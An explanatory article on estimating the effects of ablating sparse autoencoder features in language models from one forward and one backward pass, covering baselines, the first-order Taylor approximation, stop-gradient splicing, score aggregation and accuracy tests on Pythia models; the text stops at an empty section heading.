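# Gradient-based attribution of sparse features: estimating ablation effects from one forward and one backward pass

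## What is a sparse feature, and what does it mean to measure its effect?

Gradient-based attribution of sparse features is a technique for working out which parts of a language model's internal computation produce a given behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their inner workings. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks the model's internal activity into small pieces, many of which people can name, such as "plural noun". A gradient then gives a quick estimate of how much each piece matters to the output. The estimate stands in for a slower experiment, in which researchers remove one piece, run the model again and see what changes. The experiment is simple to describe, but it is harder to say exactly what removing a piece means.

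### From neurons to features

Modern language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. This vector passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately. Both layers add their output to the residual stream. At the end, the model turns the last vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

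To choose "are" over "is" after the words "The teachers", a model has to store the fact that the subject is plural. Looking for that fact in a single neuron, meaning one coordinate of one of these internal vectors, mostly fails because neurons tend to be polysemantic, which means that the same neuron responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because the model has more concepts to represent than it has coordinates, and packs them in as overlapping directions. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers rated neurons and SAE features from Pythia-70M, a small open model, and found the features significantly easier to interpret.

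An SAE is a small separate network that learns a better set of directions. Researchers take a finished language model, record its activation vectors at one place over a large amount of text, and train the SAE to rebuild each vector from as few ingredients as possible. The result is a decomposition of the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

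Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, a fixed vector of length one. The coefficient $f_i$ is its feature activation, which the SAE computes at each token position. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the SAE error, the part of the model's activation that the features do not reconstruct. A feature consists of a fixed direction and a coefficient that varies by token. Features are called sparse because nearly all their coefficients are zero at any one position.

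The dictionaries of directions are large. Marks and colleagues gave their SAEs 64 features for every dimension of the model's activation vector, and trained one SAE for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at each layer. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations.

### Which features are on, and what they leave out

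The SAE's encoder first computes a score for each feature, a weighted sum of the entries of $\mathbf{x}$ plus a constant. A selection rule then determines which scores become feature activations. The oldest rule, ReLU, keeps every positive score and replaces the negative ones with zero. TopK, which Gao and colleagues used, keeps only the $k$ largest scores. JumpReLU keeps a score unchanged only if it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each feature.

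Suppose four features score 3.1, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5. ReLU turns on three of them. TopK with $k = 2$ turns on the first two. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 for every feature turns on just the first. TopK therefore fixes the number of active features in advance, while JumpReLU lets it vary from token to token. (There is also a hybrid, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which takes the largest scores across a whole batch during training and switches to a fixed threshold afterwards.)

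In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe a problem with ReLU. Some features have scores slightly above zero even when their concept is absent, and ReLU counts all of those as active. Shifting the scores down removes these false positives but makes the genuine activations too small. A threshold avoids this because it determines whether a feature is active without changing how strongly.

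None of these rules gives a perfect reconstruction. Marks and colleagues put the SAE error at 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured 12.5% and 14.8% for public TopK SAEs at two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M. These percentages are a poor guide to how much the missing part affects the model's output. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from their largest SAE, the model's prediction loss rose to the level expected of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

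Careful experimenters therefore compute the error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ once, on the unmodified run, and add it back to the sum of features. With every feature in place, the model then behaves exactly as it did without the SAE, so any change in the output comes from the feature under test. Marks and colleagues also measure the effect of removing the error term, which shows how much of a behaviour the features miss.

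### Measuring a removal

"What the model does" has to become a single number before anyone can measure a change in it. This number is the metric, $m$. For subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues use

$$m = \log P(\text{"are"}) - \log P(\text{"is"})$$

If a model has learned subject-verb agreement, $m$ is positive after "The teachers" and negative after "The teacher". Both probabilities have the same normalising constant, which cancels in the subtraction, so $m$ equals the difference between the two logits.

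A feature's measured effect depends on the metric. For example, a feature that signals "a verb comes next" and raises both logits by the same amount has no effect on the logit difference $m$, but it could have a large effect on $\log P(\text{"are"})$ alone. Both measurements are valid, but $m$ is better for studying how the model picks the form of the verb.

With a metric in hand, the ablation effect of feature $i$ on a prompt $s$ is

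$$m\big(s \mid \mathrm{do}(f_i = f_i^{\text{base}})\big) - m(s)$$

The "do" marks an intervention, in which the experimenter sets $f_i$ to a chosen baseline value instead of waiting for a prompt on which it happens to have that value. The model runs up to the layer in question, where the SAE computes its features. The experimenter then changes one feature activation at one position and leaves the other features, the constant and the error unchanged. This adds $(f_i^{\text{base}} - f_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$ to the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$. With a baseline of zero, it subtracts the feature's contribution. All the later layers then run again on the edited vector, without rerunning the SAE's encoder, so the ablation effect includes every route by which the feature reaches the output.

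The idea predates language models and comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. If untreated patients were each given as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug, the resulting change in their outcome would be the indirect effect, the part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin. For real patients this is mostly a thought experiment, because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated.

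This is easy to do in a neural network. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was about 13. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, Vig and colleagues kept the word "nurse", set that neuron to the value it has when the word is "man", and measured how much the ratio changed. Interpretability researchers now mostly use the term activation patching for overwriting an internal value with its value from another prompt and rerunning the model. Marks and colleagues do the same with SAE features instead of neurons, and report the difference in the metric, whereas Vig and colleagues report a proportional change.

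The ablation effect is the metric after removing the feature minus the metric before, so a negative value means that the feature was raising the metric, and a positive value means that it was lowering it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example of a positive effect. The model Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing one particular feature at every position but the first raises this probability to 0.403. With $\log P(\text{"Turkish"})$ as the metric, the ablation effect is about +0.14.

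The attribution score, the gradient-based estimate, has the opposite sign by convention. It is the gradient times the feature activation, and it estimates how far the metric *falls* when the feature is set to zero. An accurate score for the Turkish feature would therefore be about −0.14. Conventions differ between papers, so readers of the originals need to check each one. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), for instance, uses the model's loss on a completion, so a *rise* after the removal marks a feature that helped to produce the completion.

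### What to put in the feature's place

There are three common baselines. Zero ablation sets the feature to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Patching sets it to its value on a second prompt, usually one that differs from the first only in the property of interest. Marks and colleagues use patched values when they have matched pairs of prompts, and zero when they have only single prompts.

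The choice can change which features look important. The example below uses invented numbers. The prompt is "The teachers", the patched values come from "The teacher", and the mean is over those two prompts. The metric changes linearly with each feature.

| Feature | Activation on "The teachers" | Activation on "The teacher" | Change in $m$ per unit | Effect, zero baseline | Effect, mean baseline | Effect, patched baseline |
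|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 3 | 0 | +1 | −3 | −1.5 | −3 |
| School vocabulary | 4 | 4 | +0.5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Singular noun | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Under zero ablation, the school feature is the second most important of the three. Under the other two baselines it has no effect, because it is equally active on both prompts. The singular feature is off to begin with, so zeroing it changes nothing, but the patched baseline switches it on and lowers the metric by 2. Zero ablation measures what a feature contributes to this output, while patching measures what it contributes to the difference between two outputs, so a researcher who confuses them will get a wrong answer even if the measurement is exact.

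Such disagreements also occur in real models, though the best numbers are for components larger than features. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson removed attention heads and MLP blocks from GPT-2 small, one at a time, on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They ranked the components by how much damage each removal caused. The ranking from patched values had a correlation of 0.825 with the ranking from mean ablation and 0.590 with the ranking from zero ablation.

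Li and Janson explain that a replacement value can do harm in two ways. It deletes information that the model needed, and it can also "spoof" the later layers by giving them a misleading input. To separate these effects, they searched for the constant that did the least damage in each component's place. For the median component, this constant did only 11% of the damage that zero did, so most of the harm measured by zero ablation came from the strange input rather than the loss of the component's information.

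Zero may be a less disruptive baseline for SAE features than for attention heads, because a feature is zero on most tokens, while an attention head almost never outputs exactly zero. But the combination of activations can still be unusual. If a "plural noun" feature is set to zero while every other trace of a plural subject remains, the model is in a state that ordinary text may never produce.

"Mean ablation" can also refer to a slightly different operation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing replace the projection of the whole activation vector onto $\mathbf{v}_i$ with its mean, rather than replacing the coefficient $f_i$. An SAE has far more features than the activation vector has dimensions, so the decoder directions overlap and the projection includes contributions from other features. This operation is a valid way to measure the effect of a direction in the model, but not the effect of one feature's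 coefficient.

### The cost of doing it exactly

Measuring each ablation effect requires a separate forward pass, or at least the part after the edited layer. A full survey needs one for each combination of feature, token position and prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculated in *AtP* that a single prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neuron nodes to test in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model. At a thousand forward passes per second, which is generous for a model of that size, one prompt would take a month, and most researchers want an average over many prompts.

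SAEs usually have more features than the model has neurons at the same place, so measuring every feature's effect separately would take even more runs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing ruled out exact measurement for their SAE of 2 million features for this reason. But only active features need a run, because setting an inactive feature to zero has exactly zero effect. The public TopK SAEs that Li studied have 32,768 features and turn on 16 of them at each position, which cuts the work by a factor of about 2,000. For a five-token prompt and one such SAE, a complete set of exact zero ablations takes 80 forward passes of a very small model, so it makes more sense to measure the effects than to estimate them.

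Removing only the active features, one at a time, is still impractical as a routine procedure for large models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models with roughly 16,000 to a million features each, of which about 10 to 150 are active on a typical token. If a model has 60 layers, three SAEs per layer and 100 active features per SAE on each token, a 1,024-token prompt has about 18 million active features to remove. That is about 150 times fewer than the neurons in Chinchilla, counting each neuron once per token.

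The choice of baseline also affects how many runs are needed. With patched values, we have to include the features that are active on the second prompt, which at most doubles the number of runs for a TopK SAE. With mean ablation, even a feature that is off on the prompt needs its own run if it fires anywhere in the reference data, because its mean is then above zero. For sweeps of this size, researchers use the gradient to estimate every feature's effect at once from one forward and one backward pass.

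## How do one forward and one backward pass score every feature?

The gradient of the metric with respect to a feature activation is the rate at which the metric changes when that activation changes slightly. If raising a "plural noun" feature's activation from 3 to 3.01 raises the metric by 0.02, the gradient is 2. Zero ablation moves the activation much further, from 3 to 0. If the rate stayed constant, the metric would fall by 3 × 2 = 6. Gradient-based attribution makes this assumption for every feature, and it is fast because one backward pass computes all the gradients.

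### Replacing a curve with a straight line

Take one prompt, and think of the metric as a function $m(f_i)$ of a single feature activation, with the rest of the model treated as in an exact ablation. The ablation effect is the difference in height between two points on this curve. Taylor's theorem rewrites that difference using the slope at the actual activation:

$$m(f_i^{\text{base}}) - m(f_i) = (f_i^{\text{base}} - f_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i} + R$$

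The remainder $R$ is the error of the straight-line approximation. For a smooth curve it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(f_i^{\text{base}} - f_i)^2\, m''(\xi)$, where $m''$ is the curvature and $\xi$ is some point between the actual activation and the baseline. It is zero if the curve is straight. Otherwise it grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance to the baseline, so a baseline twice as far away gives roughly four times the error.

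The first-order estimate simply drops $R$. With a baseline of zero, the estimated ablation effect is $-f_i\,\partial m/\partial f_i$. Flipping the sign gives the attribution score:

$$\text{score}_i = f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

With a patched baseline, the method is called attribution patching, and the estimated effect is the gradient times the change in activation, $(f_i' - f_i)\,\partial m/\partial f_i$, where $f_i'$ is the feature's activation on the second prompt.

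This method works only if the metric varies smoothly, as a logit difference does. It fails for a metric that equals 1 when "are" is the model's top prediction and 0 otherwise, because a tiny change in a feature almost never flips the prediction, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

### One gradient for the whole dictionary

Differentiating the metric separately for each feature would be as slow as ablating each feature. The chain rule avoids this. A feature affects the later layers only through the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, and raising $f_i$ by a small amount $\delta$ moves $\mathbf{x}$ by $\delta\mathbf{v}_i$. Let $\mathbf{g} = \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to $\mathbf{x}$, which has one number for each dimension of the vector. The metric then changes by $\delta\,\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i$, and so

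$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i} = \mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{g}$ is the same for every feature of the SAE at that position. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients when a network is trained, produces it for all layers and positions in one sweep from the output back to the input. Training uses this sweep to work out how to change the model's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and attribution uses the gradients with respect to the activations. After the sweep, scoring each feature takes one dot product and one multiplication.

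Here is an invented example with a three-dimensional activation vector and $\mathbf{g} = (0.3, -0.1, 0.2)$. The gradient for feature 1 is $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.34$, and its activation is 2.0, so its score is 0.68.

| Feature | Decoder direction | Activation | Gradient | Attribution score | Predicted effect of zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 2.0 | 0.34 | 0.68 | −0.68 |
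| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.5 | −0.10 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 1 raises the metric, and zeroing it should lower the metric by 0.68. Feature 2 lowers the metric, and zeroing it should raise the metric by 0.15. The two activations are of similar size, but the metric is much less sensitive to feature 2's direction, so a strong activation alone does not make a feature important. The "Turkish" prompt from Guo and colleagues provides a real example. Zeroing a second feature changed the activation vector four times as much as zeroing the feature described earlier, yet the probability of "Turkish" barely moved. The gradient-based estimates were close to the measured effects for both features.

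Suppose that on a second prompt, feature 1 has an activation of 0.5, feature 2 is still at 1.5, and feature 3 is at 1.2. The predicted effects of patching are $(0.5 - 2.0) \times 0.34 = -0.51$ for feature 1, zero for feature 2, and $1.2 \times 0.3 = +0.36$ for feature 3.

### What the passes cost

A patched baseline needs a second forward pass to compute the activations on the second prompt, but no second backward pass, because the formula uses the slope from only one of the two prompts. A zero baseline needs no extra run. A mean baseline needs a pass over a reference dataset, but researchers can do that once and reuse the averages for every prompt.

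The backward pass has to run on the prompt that the experiment edits, and papers differ on which prompt that is. *Attribution Patching*, Nanda's write-up that named the method, patches values from a "clean" prompt with the right answer into a "corrupted" prompt with the wrong one. Marks and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues instead patch other values into the clean prompt. Swapping the direction changes which slope goes into the formula, so the two estimates need not be equal and opposite. The two experiments also measure different things, since patching a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the right answer, while overwriting it in the clean run tests whether it is necessary.

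According to Nanda, a backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass, so two forward passes and one backward pass take about as much computation as four forward passes. Patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times the computation of the gradient method. The saving can be far larger for SAE features. For the 60-layer model described earlier, with a zero baseline, the gradient method replaces about 18 million reruns with the equivalent of three forward passes.

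These figures leave out the computation for the SAEs, which can be considerable. A standard transformer block has about $12d^2$ weights, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. An SAE with 64 features per dimension, as Marks and colleagues used, has $64d^2$ weights in its encoder alone. Running three such encoders at every layer takes roughly 16 times as many multiplications as running the layer itself, so one forward and one backward pass with the SAEs included take more computation than the same passes through the original model. Exact ablation also has to run the encoders once, to find out which features are active, so including the SAEs doesn't change which method is faster.

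### Features that are off

Feature 3 in the table has a gradient of 0.30, nearly as large as feature 1's, but its score is zero because its activation is zero. With a zero baseline, this score is exact no matter how curved the function is, because zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing.

Even when a feature is inactive, its gradient estimates what would happen if someone turned it on. Adding one unit of feature 3 should raise the metric by about 0.3, as long as one unit is a small enough step. The gradient is the relevant quantity for steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of a decoder direction to the activation vector to change the output. The size of a steering edit does not depend on how active the feature already was, so its first-order effect is the gradient times the chosen step, as Guo and colleagues set out.

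According to Dupre la Tour and Mossing, a large gradient picks out features that could cause a given completion, while a large attribution score picks out features that did cause it, because those features also had to be active. They therefore recommend computing attribution on completions that the model itself sampled. If a person or another model wrote the text, this model didn't produce it, so there is less for the scores to explain.

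Their own formula projects the whole activation vector onto a decoder direction, so it is an exception to the rule about inactive features. In the invented example, leaving out the constant and the SAE error, the activation vector is $2.0 \times (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 1.5 \times (0, 1, 0) = (1.2, 1.5, 1.6)$. Its projection onto feature 3's direction is 1.2, even though feature 3 is off. All of it comes from feature 1, whose direction overlaps with feature 3's. If the average projection is zero, the formula gives feature 3 a score of $0.3 \times 1.2 = 0.36$.

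### Building the features into the model's computation

The easiest way to compute the scores is to run the ordinary model, collect $\mathbf{g}$ at each SAE's location, and take its dot product with each decoder direction. Marks and colleagues mention this method but use another that gives the same numbers. They splice the SAE into the model, so that the forward pass replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with its decomposition into features, constant and error. The output stays the same, but the feature activations become part of the computation that automatic differentiation software records, so the software can return their gradients. Splicing is convenient when the downstream quantity is a feature in a later SAE instead of the final metric.

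Splicing has a trap in it. The natural way to compute the SAE error is to subtract the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i f_i\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b}$ from the original vector. Let $\mathbf{x}_{\text{in}}$ be the vector that enters the SAE and $\mathbf{x}_{\text{out}}$ the one that goes on to the next layer:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{out}} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + (\mathbf{x}_{\text{in}} - \hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

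Raising $f_i$ by one unit adds $\mathbf{v}_i$ to the reconstruction and subtracts $\mathbf{v}_i$ from the error, so that

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{x}_{\text{out}}}{\partial f_i} = \mathbf{v}_i - \mathbf{v}_i = 0$$

Every feature then has a gradient of zero, so its score is also zero. Checking the forward pass won't reveal the error, because all of its values are correct.

Applying a stop-gradient to the error fixes this by making the software treat the error as a constant when it differentiates. The derivative is then $\mathbf{v}_i$, which is correct, and the calculation matches the exact experiment, which also holds the error fixed.

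Unfortunately the stop-gradient causes a new problem for the layers before the SAE. In the original model $\mathbf{x}_{\text{out}}$ and $\mathbf{x}_{\text{in}}$ are the same vector, so the gradient should travel back past this point unchanged. Once the error counts as a constant, the only remaining route from $\mathbf{x}_{\text{in}}$ to $\mathbf{x}_{\text{out}}$ goes through the encoder and the active features. Take the three-dimensional example again, and suppose that the encoder weights for each feature are the same as its decoder direction. The gradient that reaches the earlier layers is then

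$$0.34 \times (0.6, 0, 0.8) - 0.1 \times (0, 1, 0) = (0.204, -0.1, 0.272)$$

instead of $(0.3, -0.1, 0.2)$. If there is an SAE at every layer, each one distorts the gradient further on its way back.

Marks and colleagues fix this with a pass-through gradient. During the backward pass, they overwrite the gradient at $\mathbf{x}_{\text{in}}$ with the gradient at $\mathbf{x}_{\text{out}}$. The features then get their proper gradients, and the earlier layers get the gradients they would have had without any SAE.

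The encoder's selection rule doesn't interfere with the attribution score, because the score's derivative starts at the feature activation, and the feature's own encoder comes before that. It therefore doesn't matter that a JumpReLU activation has no derivative at the threshold, where it jumps from zero to a positive value, or that TopK can switch one feature off because another has overtaken it. Guo and colleagues make the same point: the threshold affects the size of the edit, through $f_i$, but not the gradient of the output. Encoders of later SAEs don't interfere either, because the pass-through gradient bypasses them. The derivative has to pass through a threshold only when the downstream quantity is itself a feature.

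In pseudocode, the whole procedure is short:

```
function splice(x):                         # x: positions × dimensions
    f = encode(stop_gradient(x))            # f: positions × features
    store f and request its gradient
    return x + (f - stop_gradient(f)) @ V   # V: features × dimensions

logits = model(prompt), with splice applied at every SAE location
m = metric(logits)
backward(m)                                 # fills in f.grad everywhere

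score  = f * f.grad                         # zero baseline: expected fall in m
effect = (f_second - f) * f.grad            # patched baseline: expected change in m
```

The last line of `splice` combines the stop-gradient and the pass-through gradient. The value of `f - stop_gradient(f)` is zero, so the function returns `x` exactly. Differentiating that line still gives a derivative of $\mathbf{v}_i$ for each feature and lets the gradient flow back through `x` unobstructed. For a patched baseline, `f_second` comes from a forward pass on the second prompt. Researchers rarely need to write the splicing by hand because libraries can do it. The one from Decode Research, for example, has a class for running a transformer with SAEs inside it.

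The SAE error, the part of the activation that the features leave unexplained, can have a score too. The gradient with respect to the error is $\mathbf{g}$, so deleting the error should lower the metric by an estimated $\mathbf{g}\cdot\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. This score is on the same scale as the feature scores, although the error is a whole vector and not a single direction.

### Which scores add up

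The first-order estimate for several simultaneous changes is the sum of the estimates for each change. If an experimenter zeroes features 1 and 2 together, the predicted change in the metric is $-0.68 + 0.15 = -0.53$. Estimates can be added this way for any features at the same place in the model, including the same feature at different token positions, because none of them is downstream of another.

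Scores can't be added across layers, because the sum can count the same effect twice. Nanda notes that the scores of all the attention heads in layer 7 add up to the score of that attention layer, but that the same is not true of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8. Suppose an early feature has activation $A = 1$, a later feature has activation $B = 3A$, and the metric is $m = 2B = 6$. The later feature's gradient is 2 and its activation is 3, so its score is 6. The early feature's gradient is 6, since each unit of $A$ adds 3 to $B$ and therefore 6 to $m$, so its score is also 6. The two scores add up to 12, but removing both features lowers the metric by only 6. Everything in this example is linear, so each score is exactly right on its own, but the scores overlap because the early feature acts entirely through the later one.

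Even within one layer, some features can be upstream of others. In most transformers, the MLP reads the attention output of its own layer, so features of the attention output are upstream of features of the MLP output. The Pythia models that Marks and colleagues studied run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the two sets of scores can be added together. In either design, a residual-stream SAE at the end of the layer is downstream of both the attention and MLP outputs.

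Even where adding the effects of separate features is legitimate, the total is an estimate of their joint effect, with its own errors. For example, if either of two features is enough to produce the output, removing one does nothing, but removing both has a large effect. Adding the two separate effects would give zero, even if each were exact.

### Combining positions and prompts

A feature has one score for each token position of each prompt, which is usually too many to read. Marks and colleagues combine the scores in two ways. When every prompt follows the same template, so that the fourth token, for example, always plays the same role, they keep the positions separate and average the scores at each position over the prompts. Ordinary text is not aligned this way, so they sum a feature's scores over all positions in each prompt, then average the sums over the prompts. Each sum estimates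 the effect of removing the feature everywhere in the prompt at once.

Scores with opposite signs can cancel when they are added across positions. If a feature scores +0.6 at the subject of a sentence and −0.5 at a later noun, the sum is 0.1, and the feature looks less important than one that scores +0.2 at a single position. Removing the feature everywhere might indeed change little, but the sum hides two large effects that a researcher would want to see.

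It is hard to say how often scores cancel across positions for SAE features, because the available measurements are of connections between components such as attention heads and MLP layers. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on a task about completing a sentence with the right name, first by summing absolute values over positions, so that nothing could cancel, and then by summing signed scores. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when the same ranking method was used on different subsets of the data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that 7–13% of the total attribution cancelled across positions in five models. Most of that attribution (64–74%) was at the position where the model makes its prediction, which probably allowed less cancellation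 than a task that depends on many positions would.

Haklay and colleagues point out a second distortion, which taking absolute values doesn't fix. A connection with a small score at many positions can outrank one with a large score at a single position. When they compared adding up the absolute values with taking the largest one, the top 1% of connections differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% for the control. To handle prompts of different lengths, they label stretches of text by role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They add up scores within each stretch but not across stretches.

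The timing of the addition also matters. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features inside image-generating diffusion models, looks for contributing features at each position separately and merges positions only at the end. A typical graph has around 10,000 nodes before this merge. Merging first would leave out any feature whose contributions cancelled across positions.

The same choice comes up when averaging over prompts. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each prompt's estimate before averaging, so that a component that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half still ranks highly. The resulting average no longer shows the direction of the effect, and noise no longer cancels out. If a feature's scores vary randomly between −0.1 and +0.1, their signed average is near zero, but the average of their absolute values is clearly positive.

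Whichever sign is chosen, the activation and gradient have to be multiplied on each prompt before averaging across prompts. Suppose a feature is active on one prompt in ten, with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.5, and both are zero on the other nine. The average score is 0.5. Multiplying the average activation (1) by the average gradient (0.05) gives 0.05, which is ten times too small. Guo and colleagues show that the difference is the covariance between activation and gradient, which can be positive or negative. For a feature that rarely fires, the covariance can be larger than the product of the averages, and they found this for a substantial share of the features they examined.

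Dupre la Tour and Mossing also compare two completions of each prompt, one that shows an unwanted behaviour and one that does not. They score every feature on the prompt's tokens for both completions, subtract the scores, and average the differences over 35 such pairs in one case study and 148 in another. Because the prompt comes before the completion, its activations are identical in both cases and only the gradients differ. Subtracting the scores is therefore the same as using the difference between the two completions' losses as a single metric, just as the logit difference compares "are" with "is".

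### Where the method came from

Multiplying an activation by its gradient began as a way to make image-recognition networks smaller and faster. In *PerforatedCNNs*, Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues (2015) wanted to skip part of the computation at some positions in the image and fill the gaps with neighbouring values. To choose which positions to skip, they estimated how much the loss would change if an activation were set to zero. They multiplied each activation by its gradient, took the absolute value, summed over all channels at a position, and averaged over the training images.

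Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) independently derived the same formula in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. They used it to choose which feature maps to delete. A feature map is the output of a single filter across an image, not a feature in the SAE sense. The network VGG-16 has 4,224 feature maps, and finding the best subset to keep by trial would take $2^{4224}$ evaluations. Even removing one map at a time and measuring the loss, which they called the oracle, was too slow to repeat throughout the pruning. They wrote down the remainder $R$ but ignored it, largely because calculating it takes a lot of computation.

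An older pruning method, Optimal Brain Damage (1990), instead ignored the first-order term and kept the second-order one, on the grounds that the gradient of the loss averages about zero once training has finished. Molchanov and colleagues replied that the average is zero only because positive and negative values cancel, and they found the absolute values useful for choosing what to prune. In their implementation, the second-order method was also 30 times slower at estimating importance. Interpretability researchers have less reason to worry about vanishing gradients when they measure a logit difference on a chosen prompt, because training has not minimised that quantity.

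Nanda brought the idea to language models in a project at Anthropic in February and March 2022, after Chris Olah suggested looking at gradient-based approximations. The aim was now to find the most important components rather than the least important ones, and the baseline was usually the component's value on a second prompt. For this aim, the worse mistake is to give an important component a score near zero, because it may never get an exact patching run. An unimportant component with a high score does little harm, because such a run will expose it. Nanda therefore presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses, not confirm them. The write-up covered attention heads, neurons and whole layers, but also mentioned that the method could handle directions from "some overcomplete basis", if someone found a good one.

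SAEs supplied that basis. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes the work of Marks and colleagues as one of the first attempts to find circuits made of SAE features. Their main change was to treat each feature activation and each SAE error as a separate component, so Nanda's formula applied directly. For their published circuits, they averaged gradients at several points, which takes more compute but was practical because Pythia-70M is so small. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, with 2 million features to rank, used a single gradient.

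## How closely do the scores match measured ablations?

Estimates can match measurements in size or only in sign. They can rank all the features correctly by importance, or only identify the few that matter most. They can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, as these invented numbers show. Each number is the change in the metric when one feature is zeroed.

| Feature | Measured effect | Estimate A | Estimate B | Estimate C |
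|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.0 | −2.0 | −0.15 | −4.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 4 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Estimate A is half the true size for every feature, so its signs and ranking are correct. Its correlation with the measured effects is exactly 1 because correlation ignores a constant scale factor. Estimate B has every sign right and is exactly right for four of the five features, but a researcher who trusted it would discard the most important feature. Estimate C has the wrong sign for features 4 and 5, but it does the least harm of the three because those features barely matter.

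How accurate the scores need to be depends on how they will be used. If a researcher plans to ablate the top 50 features and measure the effects directly, the scores only need to place the important features in that shortlist. Their sizes also need to be accurate if the researcher will report them as effects without running any ablations.

### Tests on two Pythia models

Marks and colleagues reported an early test on SAE features in 2024. They took 30 inputs such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers", and patched in values from a prompt whose subject had the other grammatical number. They plotted the gradient-based estimate against the exact effect for features and SAE errors at individual token positions throughout Pythia-70M. The estimates matched the exact effects well in most of the model, but were too small for the MLP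 in layer 0 and for the residual stream in the early layers.

"Good" is a visual judgement here, since they published scatter plots without a correlation or an average error. The direction of the errors is also unfortunate, because an estimate that is too small can push an important feature off the shortlist, as estimate B does in the table. For these parts of the model, the averaged gradients that Marks and colleagues used for their circuits were much more accurate.

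*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports figures for a larger model of the same family, Pythia-410M. The experiment used a TopK SAE at layer 12, about halfway through the model, and zeroed 57 features in 18 groups of texts, for a total of 303 ablations. The correlation between the sizes of the estimated and measured effects was 0.987. This is excellent, but it applies to a single layer and to features that the experimenters had already selected on other texts.

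The same experiment also shows a limit of the attribution score, which estimates the change in only one chosen metric, while an ablation can also change the rest of the model's predictions. The usual measure of the total change is the KL divergence, which compares the full set of next-token probabilities before and after the ablation. The KL divergence has its minimum, zero, on the unedited run, so its gradient there is zero, and so is every first-order score. A second-order estimate avoids this problem and had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL divergence.

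### A larger comparison on four models

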